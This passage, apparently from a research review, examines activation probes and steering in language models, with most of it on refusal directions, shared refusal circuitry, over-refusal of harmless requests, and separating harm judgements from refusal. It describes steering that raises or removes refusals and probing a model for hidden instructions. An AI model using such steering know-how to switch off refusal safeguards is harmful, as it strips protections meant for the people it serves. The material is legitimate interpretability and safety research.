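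It is unclear what this probe detects. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the activations gave an AUROC of 0.683. Token confidence and simple facts about the puzzle, such as the number of proof steps, did equally well at 0.681. The probe detected more than difficulty, because in 74 per cent of 73 pairs of answers to the same puzzle, it scored the correct answer higher. But this result seems to depend on timing. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 76 per cent of the time when the wrong answer came earlier in its reply than the right one did, and 52 per cent of the time otherwise. The probe may therefore be detecting how early the answer comes. Ritchie and colleagues describe this kind of uncertainty, which makes the probe a doubtful guide to what to change.

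Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a push that would make the model answer correctly more often:

- the weights of a probe
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe weights, rescaled to match the size of the activations
- the direction in which a probe's score rises fastest
- three small trained networks that produce the push, one derived from a classifier, one trained to make the right answer more likely, and one trained by trial and error to succeed.

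The outputs changed, but none of the seven produced a consistent gain on new questions. The last network did better during training, but on 12 new tasks with four attempts each, the model succeeded 23 times with the network's push, 22 with a random push of the same size, and 21 with no push.

These tests could have missed even a large benefit. The first three methods had only six tasks per condition, and the pushes were very small. Kirin also took the steering directions from older probes, not from the one that read the first 48 tokens. The seven failed attempts are therefore weak evidence about whether a better one would succeed.

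### Unused or entangled

The simplest explanation for these failures is that the model doesn't use the signal. Gemma's wagers fit this explanation best, since they didn't follow the signal even without steering. Walsh and Barkett also asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was settled or still open, a test they regard as only diagnostic. It was right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The information was readable inside the model, but Gemma hardly used it even to answer a question about it. Some of these prompts repeated the instruction by mistake, which may have lowered its accuracy.

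The medical signal is different because erasing its direction did harm. Liu therefore thinks the error signal is entangled with computation the model needs to answer correctly. Suppose one coordinate holds both a trace of the error and part of the evidence about a disease. A probe can read the trace, but pushing along the coordinate or erasing it also changes the evidence. Liu acknowledges that the direction could instead be part of correct reasoning, which would explain the result equally well. Either way, the erasure shows that something along the direction affects the model's output, but not that it is the property the probe was trained to detect.

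Liu also supports the entanglement account with a "specificity ratio", the share of a direction's squared length that does not lie along the average of the directions for three kinds of error. The ratio for overthinking is 0.12, and Liu takes this to mean that 88 per cent of the signal is shared with the model's work on the task. But the ratio only compares error directions with each other. All three run from wrong answers to correct ones, so they could overlap heavily even if the shared part played no role in reasoning.

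The ratio for refusal is 0.999, and Liu suggests that this high specificity may be why refusal can be steered. Specificity can't be the whole reason, because a random direction in the same space would also score above 0.999, and random directions rarely steer anything.

### Corrections that differ from question to question

Correctness may be harder to steer than refusal because the correct answer changes with the question, while a refusal looks much the same whatever the request.

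Suppose a model answers yes or no. Let *a* be the answer it is about to give and *b* the answer the evidence supports, each 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose also that the activation is (*a*, *b*, *ab*). The third coordinate is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so a probe can read correctness perfectly.

| Evidence supports | Activation before a correct answer | Activation before a wrong answer | Change needed |
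|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 2) |
| no | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−2, 0, 2) |

If both kinds of question are equally common, the mean difference is (0, 0, 2). Adding it to a wrong answer makes the probe classify the answer as "correct" but leaves *a* unchanged, so the model gives the same wrong answer. The part of the change that would correct the answer cancels out in the average. No other fixed vector would work either, since a shift towards "yes" corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

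Liu's results somewhat resemble this example. Steering shifted the answers towards one of the options, and in two of the three conditions examined in detail, it made at least twice as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Braun's work on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B also fits the example. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences behind a vector pointed in similar directions, and in the example those differences are at right angles.

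Steering that varies with the activation could avoid this problem. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move activations from overthinking errors towards the average for correct answers. With it, accuracy on the test questions rose from 66.8 to 69.7 per cent, as the model corrected 140 answers but got 104 wrong that it had got right without steering. This is the only intervention of its kind that helped in the three studies, but the result comes from one run, and accuracy without steering varied between 64.0 and 67.4 per cent from run to run.

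Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the model uses the signal nonlinearly. In the example, copying *b* into *a* would correct every answer, and a linear map can do that. Liu compared the network against fixed vectors, but not against a linear map that calculates a different change for each activation.

### Badly chosen pushes

Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer or strength. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how much such choices matter in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered towards concepts such as Paris, using the difference between a model's mean activations on sentences about the concept and on neutral sentences. When they used the same strength setting for every model, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer.

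One problem with this comparison is the unit of strength. If activations have a length of 50 in one model and 200 in another, a push of length 10 is 20 per cent of the first and 5 per cent of the second. In the Qwen3 models, the raw vectors were between 12 and 27 per cent as long as the activations, with no clear relation to the model's size. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the activation *h* with

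*h* + *c* |*h*| *d* / |*d*|,

where *d* is the steering direction, the bars denote length, and *c* is the push as a fraction of the activation.

They combined this with three other controls. They chose the layer and strength using some concepts and measured the effect on others, so that a lucky setting could not inflate the result. They checked that the Paris vector made words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, that the Tokyo vector did the reverse, and that random vectors did neither. They compared the scores with those for shuffled labels or invented concepts, and gave confidence intervals.

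The table shows the share of concepts that passed the tests in five Qwen3 models. For the first row, Wu and colleagues fixed the layer at two thirds of the model's depth and gave the added vector the same length as the activation.

| Layer and strength | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

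Steering failed for most concepts in the 4B and 14B models in the first row, and the main reason seems to have been the choice of layer. Steering worked best at about 80 per cent of the depth of every model. The two rows are not strictly comparable, though, because the second also covers more concepts. The effect also rose with the steering strength *c* up to a point, then fell as the push began to damage the model's output.

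The apparent growth with size disappeared under these controls, although the confidence interval still allows a moderate increase. The original pattern depended partly on the units and partly on measuring only the probability of the first target token. When Wu and colleagues instead compared the target with a control concept, they found no significant trend even in the raw units.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that expressing intervention strength as a fraction of the activation doesn't guarantee an equal effect in every model. Sadeghi and Becker came closer to equal effects by matching interventions on their side effects.

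Reading signals was much less sensitive to the choice of method than using them for control. A linear probe could recover the latitude and longitude of cities in all 17 models. But when Wu and colleagues silenced neurons that seemed specific to English or Chinese, the result depended on how they had selected the neurons. When they chose neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, silencing the English ones hurt English more than Chinese in only 5 of 17 models. When they chose neurons by how strongly they responded to each language, silencing the English ones had this effect in 7 of the 9 models tested.

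By these standards, a badly chosen push is least likely to explain the medical result. Liu tried many layers and strengths, and the pushes changed a large share of the answers. But Liu mostly steered at the layers where the probes worked best, which may not be the layers where steering works best. As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer refusal, which raised refusals from 4 to at most 9 of 50 borderline requests. This shows that the code works, but Liu applied the refusal pushes at later layers and with greater strength, so the control can't show that the medical pushes were well placed.

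Walsh and Barkett tested only one layer and steered only at the last token. They argue that the steering was not too weak, since even weak steering should have had opposite effects at positive and negative strengths. That doesn't follow, because both effects could have been too small to measure. Their positive control was also weak. Steering Gemma towards "settled" as it judged whether outcomes were settled raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent.

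A better control would first find a layer and strength at which the push clearly changes Gemma's answer to that direct question, then use the same settings for the wagers. If the wagers still didn't change, a poorly chosen push would be a much less likely explanation.

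## Eleven kinds of refusal compared

Refusal is unusually easy to steer. But Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues used harmful requests to find their directions and cones, and those requests leave out cases such as the coins in the jar. Joad and colleagues therefore calculated a separate refusal direction for each of eleven sets of requests in three chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

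Six of the sets contain requests that a model should refuse on grounds of safety or policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice it isn't qualified to give, and two general collections of harmful requests. Two more concern the model's limits. One contains requests for things it can't do, such as transcribing a recording, and the other contains requests that treat it as a person. Another two contain questions too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activation on 32 refused requests from the set and its mean activation on 32 harmless requests that it answered, measured just before the reply begins.

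### How similar the directions are

Joad and colleagues describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. They give the full figures only for Gemma, where 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower. Hate speech and crime have almost the same direction (0.92). Incomplete questions and the XSTest requests are nearly at right angles (−0.06). The safety and policy directions form one group, and the directions for the model's limits and for unclear questions form another. Directions computed from different samples of the same set had an average similarity of 0.97 or more, so the differences between sets are not sampling noise.

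Two kinds of refusal could have a similarity of 0.5 without any shared refusal signal, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless requests lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions then leave the harmless corner 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even though the two kinds of refused request are no closer to each other than either is to the harmless ones.

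The source of the requests also seems to matter. The shared harmless pool came from the WildGuardMix dataset, so a direction fitted on requests from another dataset may also pick up differences in style between the two. The four sets about the model's limits and unclear questions all came from the CoCoNot dataset. The table shows how similar the other directions are to the directions for these four sets, averaged from the published figures.

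| Direction | Source of the refused requests | Source of the harmless requests | Average similarity to the four CoCoNot directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| General harm | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| Hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, advice | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| General safety | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

The two directions whose refused and harmless requests come from the same dataset are the least similar to the four, and the safety direction from CoCoNot itself is the most similar. Joad and colleagues are right that the directions don't group by dataset, but the dataset could still account for part of the similarity. Because the datasets also differ in content, the table isn't enough to tell how much.

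Refusals of harmless requests seem to be different again. The XSTest direction doesn't capture them, because it compares that benchmark's harmful requests with its harmless ones. Joad and colleagues separately calculated a direction from harmless requests that Gemma had refused by mistake. Its similarity was about 0.10 to the main direction for harmful requests, and 0.39 to another version of that direction fitted on XSTest. They conclude that the main direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests rather than refusal in general. They had few examples of mistaken refusals, so this direction is less certain than the others.

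### The same effect at full strength

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At the main steering strength, in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the model refused at least 88 per cent of the harmful requests and at least 85 per cent of the harmless ones. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete questions, which had a weaker effect in Llama (65 and 70 per cent) and none in Qwen (50 and 47 per cent).

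They call this a single control knob, because all the directions move the model towards refusing everything. But when nearly every direction has reached 100 per cent refusal, we can't see differences between them. The results for Gemma at lower steering strengths are more informative.

| Requests used to fit the direction | Harmless requests refused at strength 30 | At strength 60 | At strength 100 |
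|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 71% | 90% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Treat the model as a person | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| General harm | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The four safety and policy directions left out of the table behaved like the last three rows. At moderate strength, the safety directions clearly had more effect on harmless requests than pushes of the same length along the other directions. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results become nearly identical only at high strength. At strength 10, the weakest push, Gemma refused only 20 to 29 per cent of the harmless requests. This is odd, because the unsteered model should have refused 50 per cent and a push towards refusal shouldn't lower that figure. This series may have used a different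 baseline, but that would affect all the directions alike.

### A toy model with shared and separate parts

A simple model of these results, meant only as an illustration, adds a shared coordinate to the earlier three-coordinate layer. Every refused request raises the shared coordinate by 1 and one coordinate specific to its kind by 1. The bomb request is then at (1, 1, 0, 0), the question about heart medicine at (1, 0, 1, 0) and the coins at (1, 0, 0, 1). Answered requests are at (0, 0, 0, 0), so these three points are also the refusal directions. Each has a length of √2, and the weighted sum of any two is 1, so any two have a cosine similarity of 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

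Suppose a later layer adds up all four coordinates and the model refuses if the total is above 1. A push of length 1 along any of the three directions raises the total by √2 (about 1.41), so the model refuses even a harmless question about yoga. The wording of the refusal can still differ between directions. If the model takes its stated reason from the largest of the specific coordinates, a push along the coin direction makes it say that it can't see a picture of the yoga class.

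In a second version of the model, only the later layer is different. It uses just the shared coordinate, and the model refuses if that coordinate is above one half. A push of length 1 along any of the three directions raises the coordinate by 0.71, so the model again refuses the question about yoga. Refusal now depends on a single variable instead of the sum of four. Steering along the three directions has equal effects in both versions, so equal effects on behaviour don't show that the model represents the three kinds of refusal in the same way.

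Pushing along a specific coordinate alone would distinguish the two models. With the push (0, 0, 0, 1.5), the first model refuses the question about yoga, while the second still answers it. Joad and colleagues steered along whole directions, which always include any shared part. In their experiments, removing the direction for one kind of refusal left much of the other kinds intact.

The eleven directions are similar enough that they could all raise the same sum. Their average has a cosine similarity of between 0.57 and 0.96 with each of them, compared with 0.74 if every pair had a similarity of exactly 0.5. But similarity to this average doesn't predict the effects at moderate strength. At strength 30, the XSTest direction made Gemma refuse 65 per cent of harmless requests and the direction for ambiguous questions 40 per cent, although their similarities to the average are 0.57 and 0.79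 respectively. To account for this, a single sum would have to give more weight to the safety directions.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives the general version of this argument. For a small push *v*, the change in the model's output scores is approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the scores are to each coordinate. If *Jz* = 0 for some vector *z*, then *v* and *v* + *z* have the same effect. Similarly, in the version of the toy model that adds everything up, adding (0, 1, −1, 0) to a push doesn't change the decision to refuse. The paper also reports experiments on five traits other than refusal. In Llama, two vectors for sentiment had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the sentiment of the steered texts differed by only a fifth of a standard deviation. This compares the two sets of steered texts with each other, so two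 vectors that both did very little would also have produced a small difference.

### Changes in the stated reason

In Joad and colleagues' experiments, the directions differed most clearly in how the model refused. When asked how to steal from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person replied that it had no feelings and couldn't act in the real world. Steered along the direction for incomplete questions, it said it didn't understand. To measure this difference, Joad and colleagues took 25 harmful requests for each direction, all of which the unsteered model refused, and had another language model classify the model's reasons for refusing.

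With the seven safety and policy directions, including XSTest, every model gave mostly safety reasons. This is weak evidence that the directions determine the wording, and the other four are a better test, because models tend to give such reasons for refusing harmful requests anyway.

| Direction | Most common result in Gemma | In Llama | In Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
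| Beyond the model's abilities | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Ambiguous | Inability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Inability (80%) |
| Incomplete | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |

The stated reason changed strongly in Gemma and much less in Llama. With 25 replies per direction, a figure of 48 per cent could easily be 30 or 67 per cent in a larger sample. In Qwen, steering along the direction for incomplete questions stopped most of the refusals, so that direction was not a refusal vector in that model.

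The directions might reflect the topics of the requests instead of the reasons for refusing them. Joad and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite the requests used to compute a direction, keeping their topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When safety requests were turned into requests beyond the model's abilities, the recalculated direction raised the number of replies citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety refusals raised the number of replies citing safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and the other two rewrites had no effect. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. One clear success out of six seems too little to support that conclusion, but it does show that topic alone doesn't determine a direction.

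Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured the wording of refusals by counting phrases. They asked Gemma 2 9B for its hidden instructions, which it normally declines to reveal, and added the direction for harmful requests. Words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.2. More than 80 per cent of the replies were still refusals. When they gave the model harmful requests and added the direction for questions about the model itself, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.2 to 2.8.

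Khindkar and Povarova describe the first effect as about ten times the second. The first increase is only about three times as large as the second (7.8 against 2.5), and the second effect is larger relative to its starting level. The two word lists also differ, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Khindkar and Povarova used only ten requests per condition, but in the main experiment all ten replies contained more of the safety vocabulary than the average reply without steering, which makes the change in wording fairly convincing for this one model.

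### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain why steering along the different directions has similar effects. For each set of requests, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all eleven sets, and the paper calls these a shared core. The rest form a long tail of features that appear in only one or a few lists. Some of them match particular styles or subjects, such as short expressions of confusion or legal disclaimers. In their account, steering along any of the directions activates the core, and the tail determines how the refusal is worded.

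The size of the core may be misleading. Khindkar and Povarova report that about 91 features were active at a time in an autoencoder of the same size on the same model. With so few active on each request, a list of 1,000 probably contains many features that were rarely or never active on either group. These would all score near zero and could appear in every list because of how the ranking breaks ties. An overlap among the top 50 or 100 features would be better evidence.

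For steering, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of only the top ten features for each set. Adding this average also raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Some of these features recur across sets, but with different labels. GPT-4 labelled feature 7137, for example, "Malware and doxxing requests" on requests about crime and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on requests beyond the model's abilities. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that such features depend on context. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 saw only the 20 requests in each set that activated the feature most, so it described what those requests had in common. The feature is active for both kinds of request, but the labels don't reveal what it represents.

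### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

A better comparison gives each kind of refusal its own matched requests. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 groups of four questions. In one group, all four questions ask for a phone number. A model should refuse to give the number of a character in a novel because it doesn't exist, and the number of a resident of the user's building because it is private. It can answer the matching questions about the Library of Congress and the building's management office. Son and colleagues kept only the groups in which six models all refused the two questions they should refuse and answered the other two. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of each that the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

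They calculated one direction for ignorance and one for safety, each from its own matched pairs. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. In two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. The two directions were not calculated from a common pool of harmless requests, so such a pool can't explain the similarity. But the way the pairs were matched may contribute to it. In the phone number example, both refused questions concern an individual and both answered ones concern an office, and the instructions for writing the answerable questions favoured public institutions throughout.

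Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no evidence beyond the similarity between the directions, because the component is the cosine of half the angle between them. Even two directions at right angles would each have a component of 0.71.

The results were less symmetrical when Son and colleagues fitted a probe on one kind of refusal and tested it on the other. Probes fitted on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 per cent of the ignorance questions correctly, about the same share as for safety questions. Probes fitted on ignorance refusals classified 95 to 96 per cent of the ignorance questions correctly but only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety questions, where guessing would get 50 per cent. They infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component and ignorance refusals more on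 signals of their own.

A difference in strength could produce the same pattern. Suppose answered questions stay at zero, ignorance moves the activation to (2, 1, 0), and safety moves it to (1, 0, 0.5). The first coordinate is the shared signal, which is twice as strong for ignorance. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, close to the measured values. On a mean-difference probe for ignorance, ignorance refusals score 5 and the threshold is 2.5, so the probe misses safety refusals, which score 2. On a probe for safety, safety refusals score 1.25 and the threshold is 0.625, so the probe detects all the ignorance refusals, which score 2. The AUROC of the transferred probes would help to separate this explanation from that of Son and colleagues.

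Son and colleagues call their view "commit-then-specify" because they think the model first commits to refusing through a shared mechanism, and later layers then specify the grounds. As evidence that later layers specify the grounds, they show that the two kinds of refusal separate sharply in the last layers, along an axis defined by the part of the final ignorance direction that isn't shared. But when two directions of equal length are split around their midpoint, the leftover parts are exact opposites, so the two kinds must fall at opposite ends of this axis at the final layer. They also found the late separation with axes from earlier layers, which supports their view, but activations tend to grow longer in later layers, and that would enlarge any difference there.

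The order of the two steps also seems doubtful. A model can't refuse because a person is fictional unless it has already represented something about the person, so information about the grounds for refusal must come first. The late layers may only turn that information into words. The vocabulary that Son and colleagues read from the final layer fits this. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" over "sure", while the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy".

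Steering along either direction made the models refuse more answerable questions. The effect was large in Llama and small in Gemma. Steering along the part unique to the ignorance direction shifted the stated reason for refusing towards a lack of information, while steering along the part unique to the safety direction shifted it towards rules and harm. Son and colleagues show these shifts with example replies and give no counts. Joad and colleagues classified the replies, so their results are better evidence that steering can change the stated reason.

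### Three readings

Refusal could be one variable at the layers where researchers usually steer, with differences between kinds affecting only the wording. It could also be several variables, each with its own route to the reply. Or many separate inputs could feed a shared output stage, as in the version of the toy model that adds everything up. In all three cases, a strong push along any of the eleven directions could make a model refuse, so the main steering result doesn't distinguish between them, though other experiments could.

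| Experiment | One variable | Several variables | Shared output stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare directions, each with its own matched requests | Nearly the same | Unrelated | Different at first, more alike in later layers |
| Push only along the part specific to one kind | The wording changes at most | The model refuses in that kind's words | The model refuses, if the push comes before the stage |
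| Trace which later components carry the effect | The same for every kind | Different for each kind | The same from the stage onwards |

In the first experiment, the similarity between ignorance and safety refusals was 0.70 to 0.79, which is too high for unrelated variables but too low for a single one. The similarity also rose over the first quarter to half of each network and stayed fairly high after that, as we would expect if the two kinds of refusal shared a stage. But the rise could also have occurred because Son and colleagues measured the last token of the prompt, which may not yet carry information about the question in early layers.

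Nobody has properly done the second experiment. Son and colleagues came closest when they pushed along the unshared parts, but they didn't report how often this caused refusals.

For the third, the best evidence comes from *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026). The paper compares a refusal vector computed as a mean difference with two found by training, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The three had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, about a tenth of the connections between the model's later components carried 85 per cent of the steering effect. The connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90 per cent, and those found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10 per cent. Quite different directions can therefore act through largely the same connections.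 But all three vectors were fitted to harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that refusals about missing pictures also use these connections.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares kinds of request, though again only harmful ones. For each of five categories of harm, it selects the 20 per cent of MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for refusal. On average, 57 per cent of the outputs on any two categories' combined lists appear on both, compared with 11 per cent by chance. This means that about 73 per cent of each list also appears on the other. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) suggests how narrow the shared stage could be. After disrupting the connections most important for refusal, the researchers restored only the activation's component along the refusal direction at one layer. This recovered 94 per cent of the lost tendency to refuse on 64 harmful prompts. They explicitly don't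 claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces a refusal that follows the same general pattern. Features for bombs and weapons activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which then promote the opening word "I". The trace covers a single prompt, and the researchers estimate that such tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

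Khindkar and Povarova asked whether harmful requests and questions about the model itself are refused through separate circuits or a shared one, and they favour separate circuits. Features for harm affected refusal only from the middle layers on, whereas features for questions about the model had a small effect at every depth tested. However, two detectors that finish at different depths could still feed the same output stage. Silencing the harm features in the late layer they tested also weakened refusals of questions about the model, which fits a shared stage better than separate circuits. With 10 to 20 requests per comparison, several of these effects can't be distinguished from zero.

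A shared output stage seems the most likely of the three. It would explain why directions differ in the middle layers, why steering works along nearly all of them, and why later components overlap. Refusal may then be one variable only from that stage onward. For refusals unrelated to harm, the evidence for a shared stage is mainly the similarity of directions, because nobody has traced the later components for them. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The main exception is Son and colleagues' check on Gemma 3 12B, which didn't include steering. Joad and colleagues warn that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have richer or more redundant circuits, which could keep the kinds of refusal more separate.

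## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

If different kinds of refusal share an output stage, one likely input to that stage is a judgement that the request is harmful. Most experiments on refusal can't separate this judgement from the refusal itself, because the models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer nearly all the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the judgment that a request is harmful from the refusal to answer it in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. To do this, they looked at harmless requests that the models refuse and harmful requests that they answer.

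### Two places in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with closing tokens that mark where the reply begins. The model has read the full request by the first point, but it refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing tokens were missing. This suggests that some refusals form only at the closing tokens.

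At each position, Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to.

| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to the harmful, refused cluster | Closer to the harmless, answered cluster |
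| Harmless, but refused | Closer to the harmless, answered cluster | Closer to the harmful, refused cluster |

The activations therefore group by harm at the first position and by behaviour at the second. Among the request's last three tokens and all the closing tokens, the request's final token was the only one where activations for both kinds of mismatched request grouped by harm in every model.

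The two rows together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Zhao and colleagues found that, among the mismatched requests, the answered ones scored as more harmful than the refused ones. If the model refused whenever a single harm score, read at the end of the request, passed some threshold, every refused request would score higher than every answered one. Something other than that score must therefore affect the decision.

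Zhao and colleagues note that the clusters at the closing tokens might also reflect a judgement of harm, revised from the earlier one and wrong about the mismatched requests. Clustering can't settle this, so they turned to steering.

### Changing the judgement or only the reply

Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. They computed the refusal direction as the mean difference between refused and answered requests at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two. The similarity may be low partly because the directions were measured at different tokens, and a model can store the same quantity along different directions at different tokens. The similarity also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions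 diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. It had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" usually opens a helpful reply and "No" sounds like a refusal, so judging the request harmful would lead the model to answer "Certainly", while a tendency to produce refusing words would lead it to answer "No". The table shows their two examples.

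| Request and push | Answer if the push changes the judgement | Answer if it only changes the words | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, harmfulness direction added | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Cake, refusal direction added | Certainly | No | No |
| Bomb, harmfulness direction subtracted | No | Certainly | No |
| Bomb, refusal direction added | Certainly | No | No |

In both cases, the harmfulness direction seems to change the model's judgement. It can't be working by making refusal words more likely, because it made the model say "Certainly" about a cake.

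The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it generally leaves the judgement of harm unchanged. But with that direction added, the model also answered "No" about a bomb, presumably not because it judged bombs harmless. The direction seems to promote the word "No" regardless of the model's judgement, much as Kazei's directions promoted an opening "As". This effect could hide a weaker push towards judging the request harmful. Using answers that don't sound like refusals, such as "A" and "B", would show whether the judgement had also changed.

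A later paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), tried to repeat the test, with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none in a second test that matched the added vector's length to that of a random direction. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on Qwen.

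Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. This fits the account in which many separate inputs feed a shared output stage.

### Refusing what looks harmless

A model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless if refusal depends partly on something other than harmfulness. For example, it might represent a question about how to kill a frozen computer program as harmless overall, but the question contains a word that often came before a refusal in training. That word could affect the activations at the closing tokens without changing the activation at the end of the question. Such cues may differ between tasks. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the direction of mistaken refusals varies with the task.

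"Represents as harmless" may be too strong, though. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found that harmless requests which models refused had higher harmfulness scores than those they answered. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding. If harmless requests average 0 on some scale and harmful ones average 10, a refused harmless request at 3 is closer to the harmless average but still above it. The slightly raised score may have combined with another cue to cause the refusal. The two scales may also not match, because Weng and colleagues took their scores from the outputs of attention blocks, whereas Zhao and colleagues used whole activations.

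### A harm probe with the label "refusal"

Researchers often fit a probe on harmful and harmless requests and call it a refusal probe, but it may detect harmfulness instead of refusal. For example, a layer could have two coordinates, where the first is 1 if the request is harmful and the second is 1 if the model is about to refuse. The probe could separate the two kinds of request using only the first coordinate.

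| Request | Activation | Score of a harm probe | Score of a refusal probe | Score of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, answered | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the data contain only the first two rows, all three probes predict refusal with an AUROC of 1. On the last two rows, the refusal probe still has an AUROC of 1, but the sum is at chance. The harm probe has an AUROC of 0 there because it scores every refused request lower than every request that wasn't refused.

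A few mismatched requests in the test set, meaning harmful ones the model answers or harmless ones it refuses, do little to distinguish a probe for refusal from a probe for harm. Suppose half the requests are harmful, and the model refuses 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. A perfect detector of harm then predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.95, even if it holds no information about refusal beyond the harm. Researchers therefore have to report results for the two mismatched groups separately.

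Labelling prompts by refusal instead of harm doesn't separate the two if the labels nearly always agree. The choice of token from which to read activations may matter more. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used harmful and harmless labels, but its chosen directions for all four Qwen models came from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. Those directions could therefore mostly represent refusal, despite their labels.

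Reblitz-Richardson reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in text before it answers, the harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction measured at a later position. The similarity was 0.98 (after rescaling the coordinates) when both directions came from the end of the request and from overlapping sets of examples. Reblitz-Richardson calls the conclusion that refusal "reads harm" close to tautological at that position. A researcher with only the second figure might have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish harm from refusal.

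### Harm first, refusal later

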